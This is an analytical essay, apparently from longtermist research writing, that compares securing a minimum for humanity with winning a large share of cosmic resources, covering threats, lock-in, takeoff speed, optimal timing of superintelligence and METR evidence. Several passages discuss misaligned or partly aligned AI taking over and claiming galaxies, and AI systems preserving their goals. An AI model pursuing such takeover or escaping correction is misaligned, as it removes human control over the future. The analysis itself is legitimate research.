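Threats that people carry out could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose 1% of resources goes to creating the worst possible things and 99% to ideal uses. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they count ten times as much, it is worth 0.89, and if they count 100 times as much, it is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. On a bounded view that adds up good and bad separately, it is worth nothing at best. If people spend even a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats, Forethought thinks a mostly great future is likely only on views that set a ceiling on value, add good and bad together and don't give bad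 things much extra weight. On linear views that weigh good and bad equally, carried-out threats do little damage, but a mostly great future is still uncertain because groups with rival linear views gain so little from trade.

Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might lose most of their resources, because they would be less willing to make threats. Joint funding could add to the danger, since a large group that shares a fear would be a tempting target for threats. Forethought expects most members of such a group to gain overall, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would take on more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

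A rule against torture, like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would remove some of the most obvious threats. A complete ban on threats would be hard to write. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every threat to destroy something of value, and a person who demands payment not to build something terrible can claim they were going to build it anyway. Researchers have published little on the problem, partly because they worry that discussing threats will encourage people to make them.

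### How far a small share can go

If the owners can prevent threats, the value of a small share depends mainly on how much of the endowment other groups with linear values own. Suppose one linear group starts with a fraction m of the endowment and rival linear groups start with a fraction r. Suppose also that everyone else is easily satisfied and sells their distant galaxies for almost nothing, and that the linear groups buy them in proportion to what they already own. The first group then ends up with a fraction m/(m + r).

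| Rivals' starting share | Final share of a group that starts with 1% | Final share of a group that starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 9% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |

A 1% share is nearly as good as a 50% share if no rivals have roughly linear wants, but much worse if such rivals start with even a few per cent. Forethought guesses that if one person in N is an altruist, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with such wants. If one person in a thousand were an altruist and everyone started with equal wealth, altruists would end up with about 1% of what the linear groups bought. They could do better by finding hybrid goods or funding something their rivals also valued a little.

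MacAskill thinks this kind of trade is the most likely way to get close to the best feasible future. But in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* he estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve only 5–10% of the best feasible value on average.

The timing of the bargain could matter as much as the number of rivals. People who bargain before AI has made them rich might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for a secure and comfortable life. If they already have that life when the bargaining starts, altruists will have much less to offer them.

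## How takeoff speed affects what must be settled first

Timing matters for more than trade. People can postpone dealing with a problem if they can still undo the damage later, but they have to prevent permanent losses. The faster AI advances, the more of these losses they have to prevent at once.

Humanity can't recover from extinction, but another civilisation might take its place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. If no species did, it gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a one in four chance that nobody would ever use the endowment. If the replacements would do as well as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears. These estimates are guesses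 about events nobody has observed, and the reduction doesn't apply for anyone who cares about the survival of humans in particular.

Whether a small share is permanent depends on whether anyone else owns the rest. If humanity stayed in the solar system for a thousand years while the other stars remained unclaimed, about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would become unreachable, and humanity could still settle the others. If AI systems or a rival already owned those stars, humanity could gain more only through gifts, trade or war. This second case is permanent disempowerment, even though daily life around the Sun might be the same in both.

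### Two ways to make an arrangement last

Forethought, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a dominant government could use AI to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would make every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that didn't. It would store copies of the system in many places so that no single disaster could destroy it. An AI that keeps learning might drift from its purpose, so the government would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still understood the constitution as it was meant.

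A misaligned AI could preserve its own goals in the same way, and a partly aligned one could preserve whatever weight it gave to human interests when it took control. Preserving that weight would make a guaranteed minimum more dependable, but it could also fix humanity's share at whatever level the weight produced.

Settling space could also make an arrangement permanent. Forethought finds it plausible that a group with mature technology could defend a star system against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit particular targets from light years away, while the defender could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy everything worth taking. If defence is that strong, the first owners can keep what they claim. A "finders keepers" rule would then give lasting power to whoever was most powerful when the ships left, and an auction would give it to whoever was richest.

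Nobody knows whether defenders will have this advantage. Castles and trenches protected people only until someone invented a way past them. But if attackers had the advantage, the strongest power might conquer all its rivals, and that outcome could be just as permanent.

Space settlement could start soon after takeoff. Forethought estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach. Each spacecraft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival. Even within the solar system, a country or company that captured a large part of the Sun's output could have about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that such a country or company could then outgrow everyone else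 without fighting, and suggests restricting these resource grabs and delaying settlement. Those restrictions would have to be in force before anyone became powerful enough to ignore them.

### Whether early choices wash out

History gives good reason to doubt that any of this would last. Empires, religions and constitutions have changed constantly, and hardly anyone could have predicted how their choices would affect the world thousands of years later. This supports the argument for maxipok that only a catastrophe has permanent effects.

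Forethought replies that this constant change had causes that advanced technology could remove. Rulers die, and they can't decide what the next generation will value. New inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. With AI, a ruler might live indefinitely and design successors who share the same values. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Technology would also change more slowly as people ran out of things to discover.

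A ruler who is secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for another forty, so they wouldn't need a permanent system at the start. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The regime then has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. So a lock-in can begin well before anyone has the technology to make it permanent, but only if the risk of losing power keeps falling from one period to the next.

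The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that lock-in would last forever. In a billion years, ships travelling at almost the speed of light would have reached only about one part in 4,500 of the affectable universe, so the aliens might take much of what remained. But a billion years is long enough for most purposes, and if settled systems are easy to defend, their owners could still keep them after the aliens arrived.

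These replies show that early choices could last, but not that anyone can predict which choices will turn out well. MacAskill himself estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the uncertainty (measured by variance) about how good the future will be. He attributes most of that third to things other than extinction or AI takeover. If he's right, some important decisions will soon become permanent, and the people making them may not understand them well. That is a reason to postpone those decisions if postponing them would do little harm.

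### What a delay would cost

At Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, a century's delay would lose only 300 of 20 billion galaxies. For the delay to be worthwhile, someone with a linear view who thought humanity had a 50% chance of a good outcome would only need it to raise that chance to 50.000001%. An equally small improvement in the speed of the ships, or in how well people used each galaxy, would also make up for the loss.

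| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If the universe instead collapsed in 20 billion years, a century would still be only one part in 200 million of the remaining time.

The danger of something going wrong during the delay matters much more. If a century of waiting added even a 0.1% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be 50,000 times as large as the loss of the 300 galaxies. Waiting might also let a dictator take over or a reckless developer catch up with a careful one. So whether a delay is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether it makes the world safer or wiser.

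### Why people alive today might prefer to hurry

People alive now would lose much more from waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they have 1,400, because everyone's yearly risk of death stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is today. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

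(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

People might also be able to make the launch safer by waiting. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to wait is then

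t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5% it's best to launch immediately. It is also best to launch immediately if the risk starts at 50% but falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, because people would be dying too quickly for the extra safety to be worth it.

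This looks like the opposite of Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would be worth ten million years of delay. The conclusions differ because the new paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. In its model, each of them has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, which is 125 million times the fraction of galaxies lost in a year. Bostrom points out the contrast himself and leaves the analysis of future generations' interests to later work.

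The same approach can show how large the difference is. Suppose someone has a linear view and counts everyone who might ever live, and each year of delay reduces the future's expected value by a fraction c. They should launch when the risk has fallen to c/(c + r), where r is the rate at which the risk falls each year. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Who counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
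|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% chance of death | 9 years | 19% |
| Everyone who might ever live | Receding galaxies only | 184 years | 2 in a billion |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.01% risk of extinction | 59 years | 0.09% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% risk of extinction | 38 years | 0.9% |

The 184-year wait is too long to take literally, because safety research would run out of easy improvements long before then. But even when other sources of danger are substantial, counting future people makes the best wait at least four times as long and makes a 19% risk at launch look reckless.

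Bostrom tries many variations. Caring less about later years usually favours a longer wait, as does valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. If life after the launch would be much better, or if the interests of the worst off count for more, the best launch date moves earlier. The most revealing variation changes the death rate. If people became confident that other medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would be about as dangerous for them as a wait of less than ten years is now, so they could wait longer.

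In Bostrom's models, a small share is also very different from extinction. A person needs very few resources to live for 1,400 years, so a partly aligned AI that looked after the living and kept everything else would give them nearly all they wanted. Bostrom says the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since a misaligned system might not kill everyone. People who want a guaranteed minimum can therefore disagree about speed. Someone who wants it for their parents may be in a hurry, but someone who wants it for the species can wait, as can someone who wants humanity to have most of the endowment.

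Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build a system capable of superhuman work, because they can then test that system and use its help. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who cares about future generations would want a longer pause, but might well agree with Bostrom about when it should start. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret or military projects, or requiring a system of control that later turns totalitarian.

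### Fast and slow takeoff

A pause like this is hard to manage if AI improves very quickly. Suppose developers need six months to find and fix a flaw in a system's goals. If AI capability doubles every year, the newest systems will be about 1.4 times as capable by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, and the fix may no longer work on them.

By the same arithmetic, a company or country with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival in the slow case and 64 times as capable in the fast one. A fast takeoff is therefore more likely to give one group a decisive strategic advantage. It also leaves less time to bargain with AI systems. If a company needs a year to make a deal with an AI and show that it kept its promise, it could build a record of five kept promises in a five-year takeoff but couldn't complete one in a six-month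 takeoff.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help. It argues that takeoff will probably be faster if this automation comes early. Better software can feed back into AI research much more quickly than new chip factories can, and AI systems will probably be able to automate software work first. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, automation will come later and progress after it will be slower.

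In a slower takeoff, institutions get more warning and may be able to use human-level AI workers for a while to understand and solve the problems. Developers can also rely more on trusted weaker systems to watch over stronger ones, which doesn't work well if the gap between them is large. However, today's systems may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing, and a slower takeoff could give a kind of AI that is harder to align time to replace them.

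A slow takeoff has drawbacks too. It leaves more years before superintelligence in which someone could use AI to make a pandemic or start a great-power war. Forethought also expects China to have more influence if AI arrives later and counts this as a loss because it thinks authoritarian governments are less likely to produce the best futures.

| AI research automated by | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
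|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both authors put 2035 highest. They lower the figure for 2027 because of the risk that a few people seize power, and the figure for 2045 because of authoritarian influence. But their estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and they say they might have put 2027 highest on another day.

Forethought uses these figures to decide where effort has the most leverage, meaning the most effect if a given scenario happens. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of AI takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by one point in the 2035 scenario. On the first author's figures, the gains are 0.0032 and 0.0027, which favors working on the earlier scenario. On the second author's, they are nearly equal, at 0.00066 and 0.00068. Forethought concludes that people who can already do useful work on preventing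 takeover should plan for the 2027 scenario. Funders should focus more on 2035, because they need time to find good uses for their money. People who want to improve the futures in which humans stay in control should tentatively plan for 2045, since that work is wasted if AI takes over and takeover seems less likely on longer timelines.

Short timelines favour work on survival, and long ones favour work on how humanity would use a large share. But priorities should depend on both how much difference the work would make in each scenario and how likely that scenario is, and recent evidence has made short timelines more likely.

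In November, the AI evaluation organisation METR published two reports on the pace of progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of tasks that the best models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially in the update. For the second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined progress inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that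 METR found capabilities there advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Faster progress now doesn't prove that takeoff will be explosive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the findings moved him strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. More capable AI clearly provides more research labour, but experiments also need computing power. A shortage of it could still slow progress later, though it hasn't prevented a doubling so far.

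Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America, models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If this gap persists, AI could speed up its own development well before it can help people decide what to do with the results.

### Securing survival first

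If people don't yet know how to use the endowment well, they could secure survival first and leave the rest until they know more. MacAskill's version of this strategy aims for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a halfway stage from which society can reach one of the best futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help. A viatopia might have abundant wealth, very little risk of catastrophe, and good ways to settle conflicts and debate values. One possible form is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity works out what the best society would be before committing itself.

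MacAskill offers this as an alternative to two other approaches. One is designing a utopia, which people have done badly for centuries. The other is solving problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. The figures for delay support him, because they imply that humanity can spend a thousand years thinking and lose almost nothing if waiting is safe.

Whatever makes waiting safe may also prevent people from moving on. MacAskill wants viatopia to keep many futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. But a government strong enough to stop every dangerous project and unauthorised spaceship could use that strength to stay in power. It might begin with a ten-year emergency mandate and use each period in power to secure a longer one, reaching lock-in escape velocity. Laws that expire unless renewed would help, but only if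 the AI systems that enforce them stop doing so once they expire.

The first stage could also close off the second if someone else takes the other galaxies first. A partly aligned AI might keep everyone on Earth safe and comfortable while they reflected for as long as they liked, but settle every other galaxy in the meantime. People might also sell or sign away distant galaxies to secure a minimum, and only later discover a good use for them. In both cases survival is secure, but the decision that the long reflection was meant to inform has already been made by default.

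Suppose going straight for a large share gives an 80% chance of survival with the share still available, and securing survival first raises the chance of survival to 95%. If value grows linearly with humanity's share, securing survival first is better only if survivors have more than about an 84% chance of still being able to claim the large share, since 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.8. If a single star provides nearly all the value, the extra 15 percentage points of survival are worth having even if that chance is zero.

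The speed of takeoff affects how much can safely wait until the second stage. In a slow takeoff, people could agree on limits for AI systems first and negotiate over space later, as each problem arose. Before a fast one, they would need AI systems that still accept correction, limits on whoever enforces the peace, and a ban on claiming other stars. Rival powers would also have to agree on minimum shares before they knew who was winning. People could decide what to do with the galaxies much later, as long as nobody had taken them.

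## Comparing the two aims when alignment may partly succeed

A small model can quantify the choice between a minimum and a large share. Its figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how much either kind of work changes the odds.

### A galaxy or half of everything

Suppose alignment may partly succeed, and humanity could end up with nothing, one galaxy or half of the endowment. A project called the floor effort would move five percentage points of probability from nothing to one galaxy. Another, the share effort, costs the same and would move one percentage point from one galaxy to half of the endowment. Assume for now that people make ideal use of whatever they hold and that nobody else creates any value.

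The floor effort then gains 5% of the value of a galaxy, and the share effort gains 1% of the difference in value between a half share and a galaxy.

| View | Gain from the floor effort | Gain from the share effort | Better effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5 parts in a trillion | 0.005 | Share, by two billion times |
| Logarithmic, returns diminish from one galaxy | 0.0015 | 0.0094 | Share, by about six times |
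| Logarithmic, returns diminish from one star | 0.027 | 0.0045 | Floor, by about six times |
| Bounded, with a galaxy at 0.8 and half at 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | Floor, by 20 times |

The bounded row shows a larger gain from the share effort than the curve 1 − 0.2^n would. On that curve, a galaxy is already so close to the ceiling that the share effort would gain almost nothing.

Suppose both efforts move the same amount of probability, p, and let m be the value of the minimum and h the value of the larger share. The floor effort gains pm and the share effort gains p(h − m), so the floor effort is better whenever m is more than half of h. This is the same as preferring the minimum for certain to a coin flip between the larger share and nothing. If the floor effort moves five times as much probability as the share effort, as in the table, it is better whenever m is more than a sixth of h.

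People can use gambles like these to test their own views. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill compared a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view the gamble is twice as good, but he thought choosing it would be a problem. Since 10% is not a tiny probability, his doubts about linear views aren't only about tiny probabilities. He added that views with diminishing returns also have serious problems, and that he wasn't excited about any view.

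On the logarithmic view, the two efforts are nearly tied when they move equal amounts of probability. If returns start to diminish at one star, a galaxy has 53% of the best feasible value and half of everything has 99%, so the minimum is worth just over half as much as the larger share. But a plain logarithm falls without limit as resources approach zero, which would make extinction infinitely bad. Anyone who uses one therefore has to choose a zero point, an amount of resources below which the curve flattens out. For equal shifts in probability, the efforts tie if the zero point is about 50 stars, while a lower one favours the floor effort and a higher one favours the share effort. It is hard to think of a moral reason to choose one star over a hundred. If the floor effort moves five times as much probability, the tie comes at about five billion stars, or a hundredth of the Milky Way.

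The two-billion-fold advantage on the linear view depends on the strict assumption that humanity always gets only one galaxy when the floor effort saves it from getting nothing. If humanity instead got half of everything in a fifth of those cases, weighted by probability, the two efforts would be equally good on this view. For someone who holds it, almost all the value of preserving humanity comes from the chance that the survivors get much more than the minimum, so they should check whether any plan for survival leaves that chance open.

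Some plans for securing the floor would lower the chance of getting half, for example if people gave up their claim to distant galaxies in return for safety. On the linear view, the floor effort is not worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than five parts in a trillion. On the bounded view in the table, it would be worthwhile even if it shifted almost 20 percentage points of probability from getting half to getting one galaxy.

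### What the rest of the universe is worth in other hands

The model so far gives no value to what AI systems do with their galaxies. Suppose instead that they get some fraction a of the ideal value from each of their stars, while humans still get all of it from theirs. On a linear view, the effect depends on what the floor effort prevents.

If the minimum effort works by preventing an AI from killing everyone, AI systems hold nearly all the endowment whether or not it succeeds. Both the minimum effort and the share effort then transfer stars from AI systems to humans, so each gain is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − a, and the share effort remains two billion times better.

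If the floor effort instead prevents a catastrophe that would have left the universe empty, such as a pandemic before anyone has built AI systems that can survive without people, saving humanity also makes the AI civilisation possible. The floor effort now gains about 0.05a, and the share effort about 0.005(1 − a).

| Value AI systems get from each star | Gain from the floor effort | Gain from the share effort |
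|---|---|---|
| −1% of the ideal | −0.0005 | 0.0051 |
| 0 | 2.5 parts in a trillion | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 9% | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Even if AI systems would use a star only 1% as well as humans would, the advantage of the share effort falls from two billion times to about ten times. The two efforts are equally valuable when AI systems would use a star one eleventh as well as humans would. If humans would achieve only a tenth of the ideal, AI systems would need to achieve less than 1% of the ideal for the efforts to tie. If AI systems would use the stars better than humans, a large human share would make the future worse.

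Whether AI systems would create anything of value depends partly on whether they would be conscious. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance of many conscious AIs after an AI takeover at 80% or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single system with no consciousness and no interest in anything humans value. David Manheim thought developers would probably find unconscious systems simpler and more useful.

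Fin Moorhouse replied to Colbourn by citing the octopus, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates was a worm with a very basic nervous system. If octopuses are conscious, either consciousness evolved at least twice or a nervous system that basic was enough for it. This is some evidence that consciousness doesn't require a brain descended from one like ours, though octopuses and humans, unlike AI systems, are both animals shaped by natural selection. Even if AIs were conscious, their lives could be barely worth living, or worse.

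The bounded view has a different problem. AI systems that used the whole endowment would bring value to the ceiling even at a billionth of the ideal efficiency, so a human galaxy would add almost nothing. The bounded case for a minimum therefore works only if the AI systems create no value, or if the ceiling applies only to what happens to humanity. Many people do care about humanity in particular, but the belief that value has a limit doesn't imply that commitment.

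Aliens could also use the resources humanity left behind. Forethought guessed that a successor species or aliens might do as well as humanity, and so reduced its estimate of the value of preventing extinction by about 75%. In the symposium, Maxime Riché suggested a reduction of 75–90%, based on the hypotheses that other civilisations would claim most of the resources anyway and would produce about as much value from each unit as humanity's descendants would.

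Riché estimates that aliens would recover at least 84% of the resources, if one accepts evidential decision theory, under which people treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose. Without that theory, he says, the first hypothesis may be quite wrong. For the second, he argues that we have little reason to expect humans to differ much from aliens in either direction, because we know too little about how a civilisation's origins affect what it does millions of years later.

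MacAskill accepted part of this but thought it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. He also doubted that people can assume humanity is typical while trying to change how well its future goes. If work today could raise the value of humanity's future, it isn't clear which version of that future an average alien civilisation should match. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, added that people have some control over what humans do but none over what aliens do.

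If Riché is right, a partly aligned AI could do more damage than an extinction that left no AI behind, because it would take the galaxies before aliens arrived. Suppose humans and aliens would both achieve 10% of the ideal from each star and AI systems 1%. On a linear view, extinction without AI would have a value of 0.084, while a future with one human galaxy and AI systems everywhere else would have a value of 0.01. Even an equal split between humans and AI systems would be worth only 0.055. These results depend heavily on guesses about civilisations that nobody has observed, so they are a poor basis for being less careful about extinction.

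### Choosing without knowing which moral view is right

Someone unsure whether value is linear or bounded might give each view a probability and average the results, but they need a common scale to do so. Suppose that, on both views, getting nothing has a value of 0 and getting half of everything has a value of 1. The linear gain from the share effort in the first table then doubles to 0.01, and the floor effort is better unless they are more than about 79% confident in the linear view. If they instead give a galaxy the same value, 0.8, on both views, half of everything has a value of 8 billion on the linear view. The share effort is then better if they give the linear view even a one in two billion chance of being right.

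Neither scale follows from the moral views. A moral view determines how large one difference in value is compared with another, but not the unit for measuring them, just as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Forethought works through the problem with three utilitarian views and the cautious and ambitious options described at the start, which it calls safety-focused and upside-focused. One of the views has no limits on value, one has limits in both directions, and one limits only how good things can get.

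| Outcome | Chance, cautious option | Chance, ambitious option | Value, no limits | Value, limits both ways | Value, limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 stands for a very small number, and in the last row, dystopia counts as the worst feasible future. Multiplying the chances by the values shows how the two aims compare under each view.

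| View | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits both ways | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Two of the three views favour the cautious option, but the views differ greatly in how much is at stake. The simplest way to combine them is to keep extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, then average the scores. With equal confidence in each view, the cautious option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. The last view accounts for almost all of that difference, because it places the worst future 10,000 times as far below extinction as the best future is above it.

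Forethought thinks this method is implausible because it makes the weight of each view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was over a billion times better than it had seemed. If the method keeps that future's value at 1, one happy planet now counts for less than a billionth of what it did before on the unbounded view, but about the same on a bounded view. It would be absurd for the discovery of more galaxies to make the unbounded view almost irrelevant to choices about a single planet. The same objection applies to a scale that fixes the distance from the worst future to the best, although on the table's figures that scale slightly favours the ambitious option.

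A more promising method gives each view's values the same variance, a measure of spread, across a fixed set of possible outcomes. This is meant to prevent any view from having higher stakes than another in general. Under Forethought's assumptions, the two options score close to each other, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

But the result can depend heavily on how likely each outcome is in the fixed set. If all four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the ambitious option scores higher, at 0.46 to 0.35. If the chances in the set are instead 10% for near-best futures, 45% for common-sense utopia, 44.9% for extinction and 0.1% for dystopia, the cautious option scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.08. When dystopia is rare in the set, values on the last view are less spread out, so equalising the variance magnifies them. The ambitious option's 10% chance of dystopia then counts much more heavily.

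Forethought's third method compares the views in pairs, looking for points on which they seem to agree. On both the view with no limits and the view that limits only good, additional bad things are equally bad however many already exist. These two views also imply the same choices whenever only bad things are at stake, so it is natural to give their worst futures the same value, −10,000. The two bounded views seem to agree about everything from extinction up to the ceiling, so their best futures can both stay at 1. But on the view with no limits, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so the best future must have a value of 10,000.

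| Common scale | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Same variance, four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Same variance, dystopia rare | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

(The units differ between rows, so only the two numbers in the same row can be compared.)

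Pairwise comparison makes the ambitious option about ten times as good, because the view with no limits now has far more at stake than the others. Forethought tentatively concludes that on the more plausible scales, views without limits should have the most influence over choices between futures better than extinction. That supports aiming for a large share, but it also makes the result depend on the view many people find least believable, which someone could reasonably take as a reason to doubt the method.

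The methods rank the two options differently mostly because of the risk of dystopia. If the ambitious option's 10% chance of dystopia were a chance of extinction instead, it would win in every row, by 0.70 to 0.53 on the first scale. So someone who can't decide how to compare moral views still has a good reason to look for ways to pursue a large share without risking the worst futures.

All three views assume that creating more happy people makes the future better, but some people reject this. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, did so in the symposium with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". If he is right, filling another galaxy with happy people doesn't in itself make the future better. Another participant, Lukas Gloor, found common-sense utopia appealing because it gives existing people continuity and many of them don't have goals that need vast resources.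 The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought the arguments against St Jules's position were extremely strong.

### Neglect, cost and the chance of success

On the linear and bounded views, costs would have to differ enormously to reverse the ranking in the first table. On the bounded view, the floor effort could cost 19 times as much as the share effort and still be a better use of money. On the linear view, the share effort could have a one-in-a-million chance of working at all and still be 2,000 times better than the floor effort. Cost and tractability matter most to people whose views fall between these two, or who refuse to act on such small chances.

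Preventing extinction has far more potential supporters than improving how people use distant galaxies. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at around $10 million per life saved. MacAskill calculated from this that Americans should be willing to pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He didn't expect them to spend that much, but thought they would spend more as the dangers became clearer. Christopher Clay and the host, Toby Tremlett, doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions shows what the public would pay to survive.

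By contrast, MacAskill said, hardly anyone is interested in whether people put resources beyond the solar system to their best use, or whether a misaligned AI that killed everyone would at least produce a somewhat better future. The first researchers in a neglected field can often do the most valuable work. But the lack of interest could also mean there is little useful work to do.

MacAskill was optimistic about work on better futures for several reasons. Few people have explored the area, so nobody can be confident that progress is impossible, and it includes many separate problems that are unlikely to all be hopeless. The history of work on AI takeover influenced him most. A decade earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, and almost no organisations worked on it. By 2025, dozens did. This shows that a field can grow from very little, but it is weak evidence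 that the work has lowered the risk.

Mogensen raised the familiar doubt that changes to values and institutions may fade, while extinction is permanent. The case for trying to improve humanity's share, or how humanity uses it, therefore depends on values and institutions being locked in fairly soon. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

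John used an example to estimate how much more tractable preventing extinction would have to be to be a better choice than improving the survivors' future. In his example, extinction has a 90% chance, and the best attainable future is 1,000 times as good as the one survivors would otherwise get. If that ordinary future is worth 1, the world now has an expected value of 0.1. Preventing extinction raises this to 1, and making sure that survivors get the best future raises it to 100. John concluded that preventing extinction would have to be ten times as tractable, but his assumptions imply a factor of about 111, since the gains are 0.9 and 99.9.

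Colbourn objected that the best future also requires aligning a superintelligence, which nobody has shown is possible. If he is right, work on the best futures can't succeed without work on survival. But research into how people should use a large share might still have to start before alignment succeeds, if the chance to use its results will be brief.

Some efforts to increase a share would also meet opposition, because one group's gain is another's loss. John described attempts to change humanity's long-term direction as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. He saw neglect as a reason to favour changes that redistribute power only in the future, since few powerful people compete for that power. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Ozzie Gooen similarly feared that if utilitarians campaigned publicly for 5% of the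 universe, which others would then lose, other groups would start to think the same way. Efforts to increase humanity's share relative to misaligned AI would have fewer human opponents, as would work on agreements that benefit everyone.

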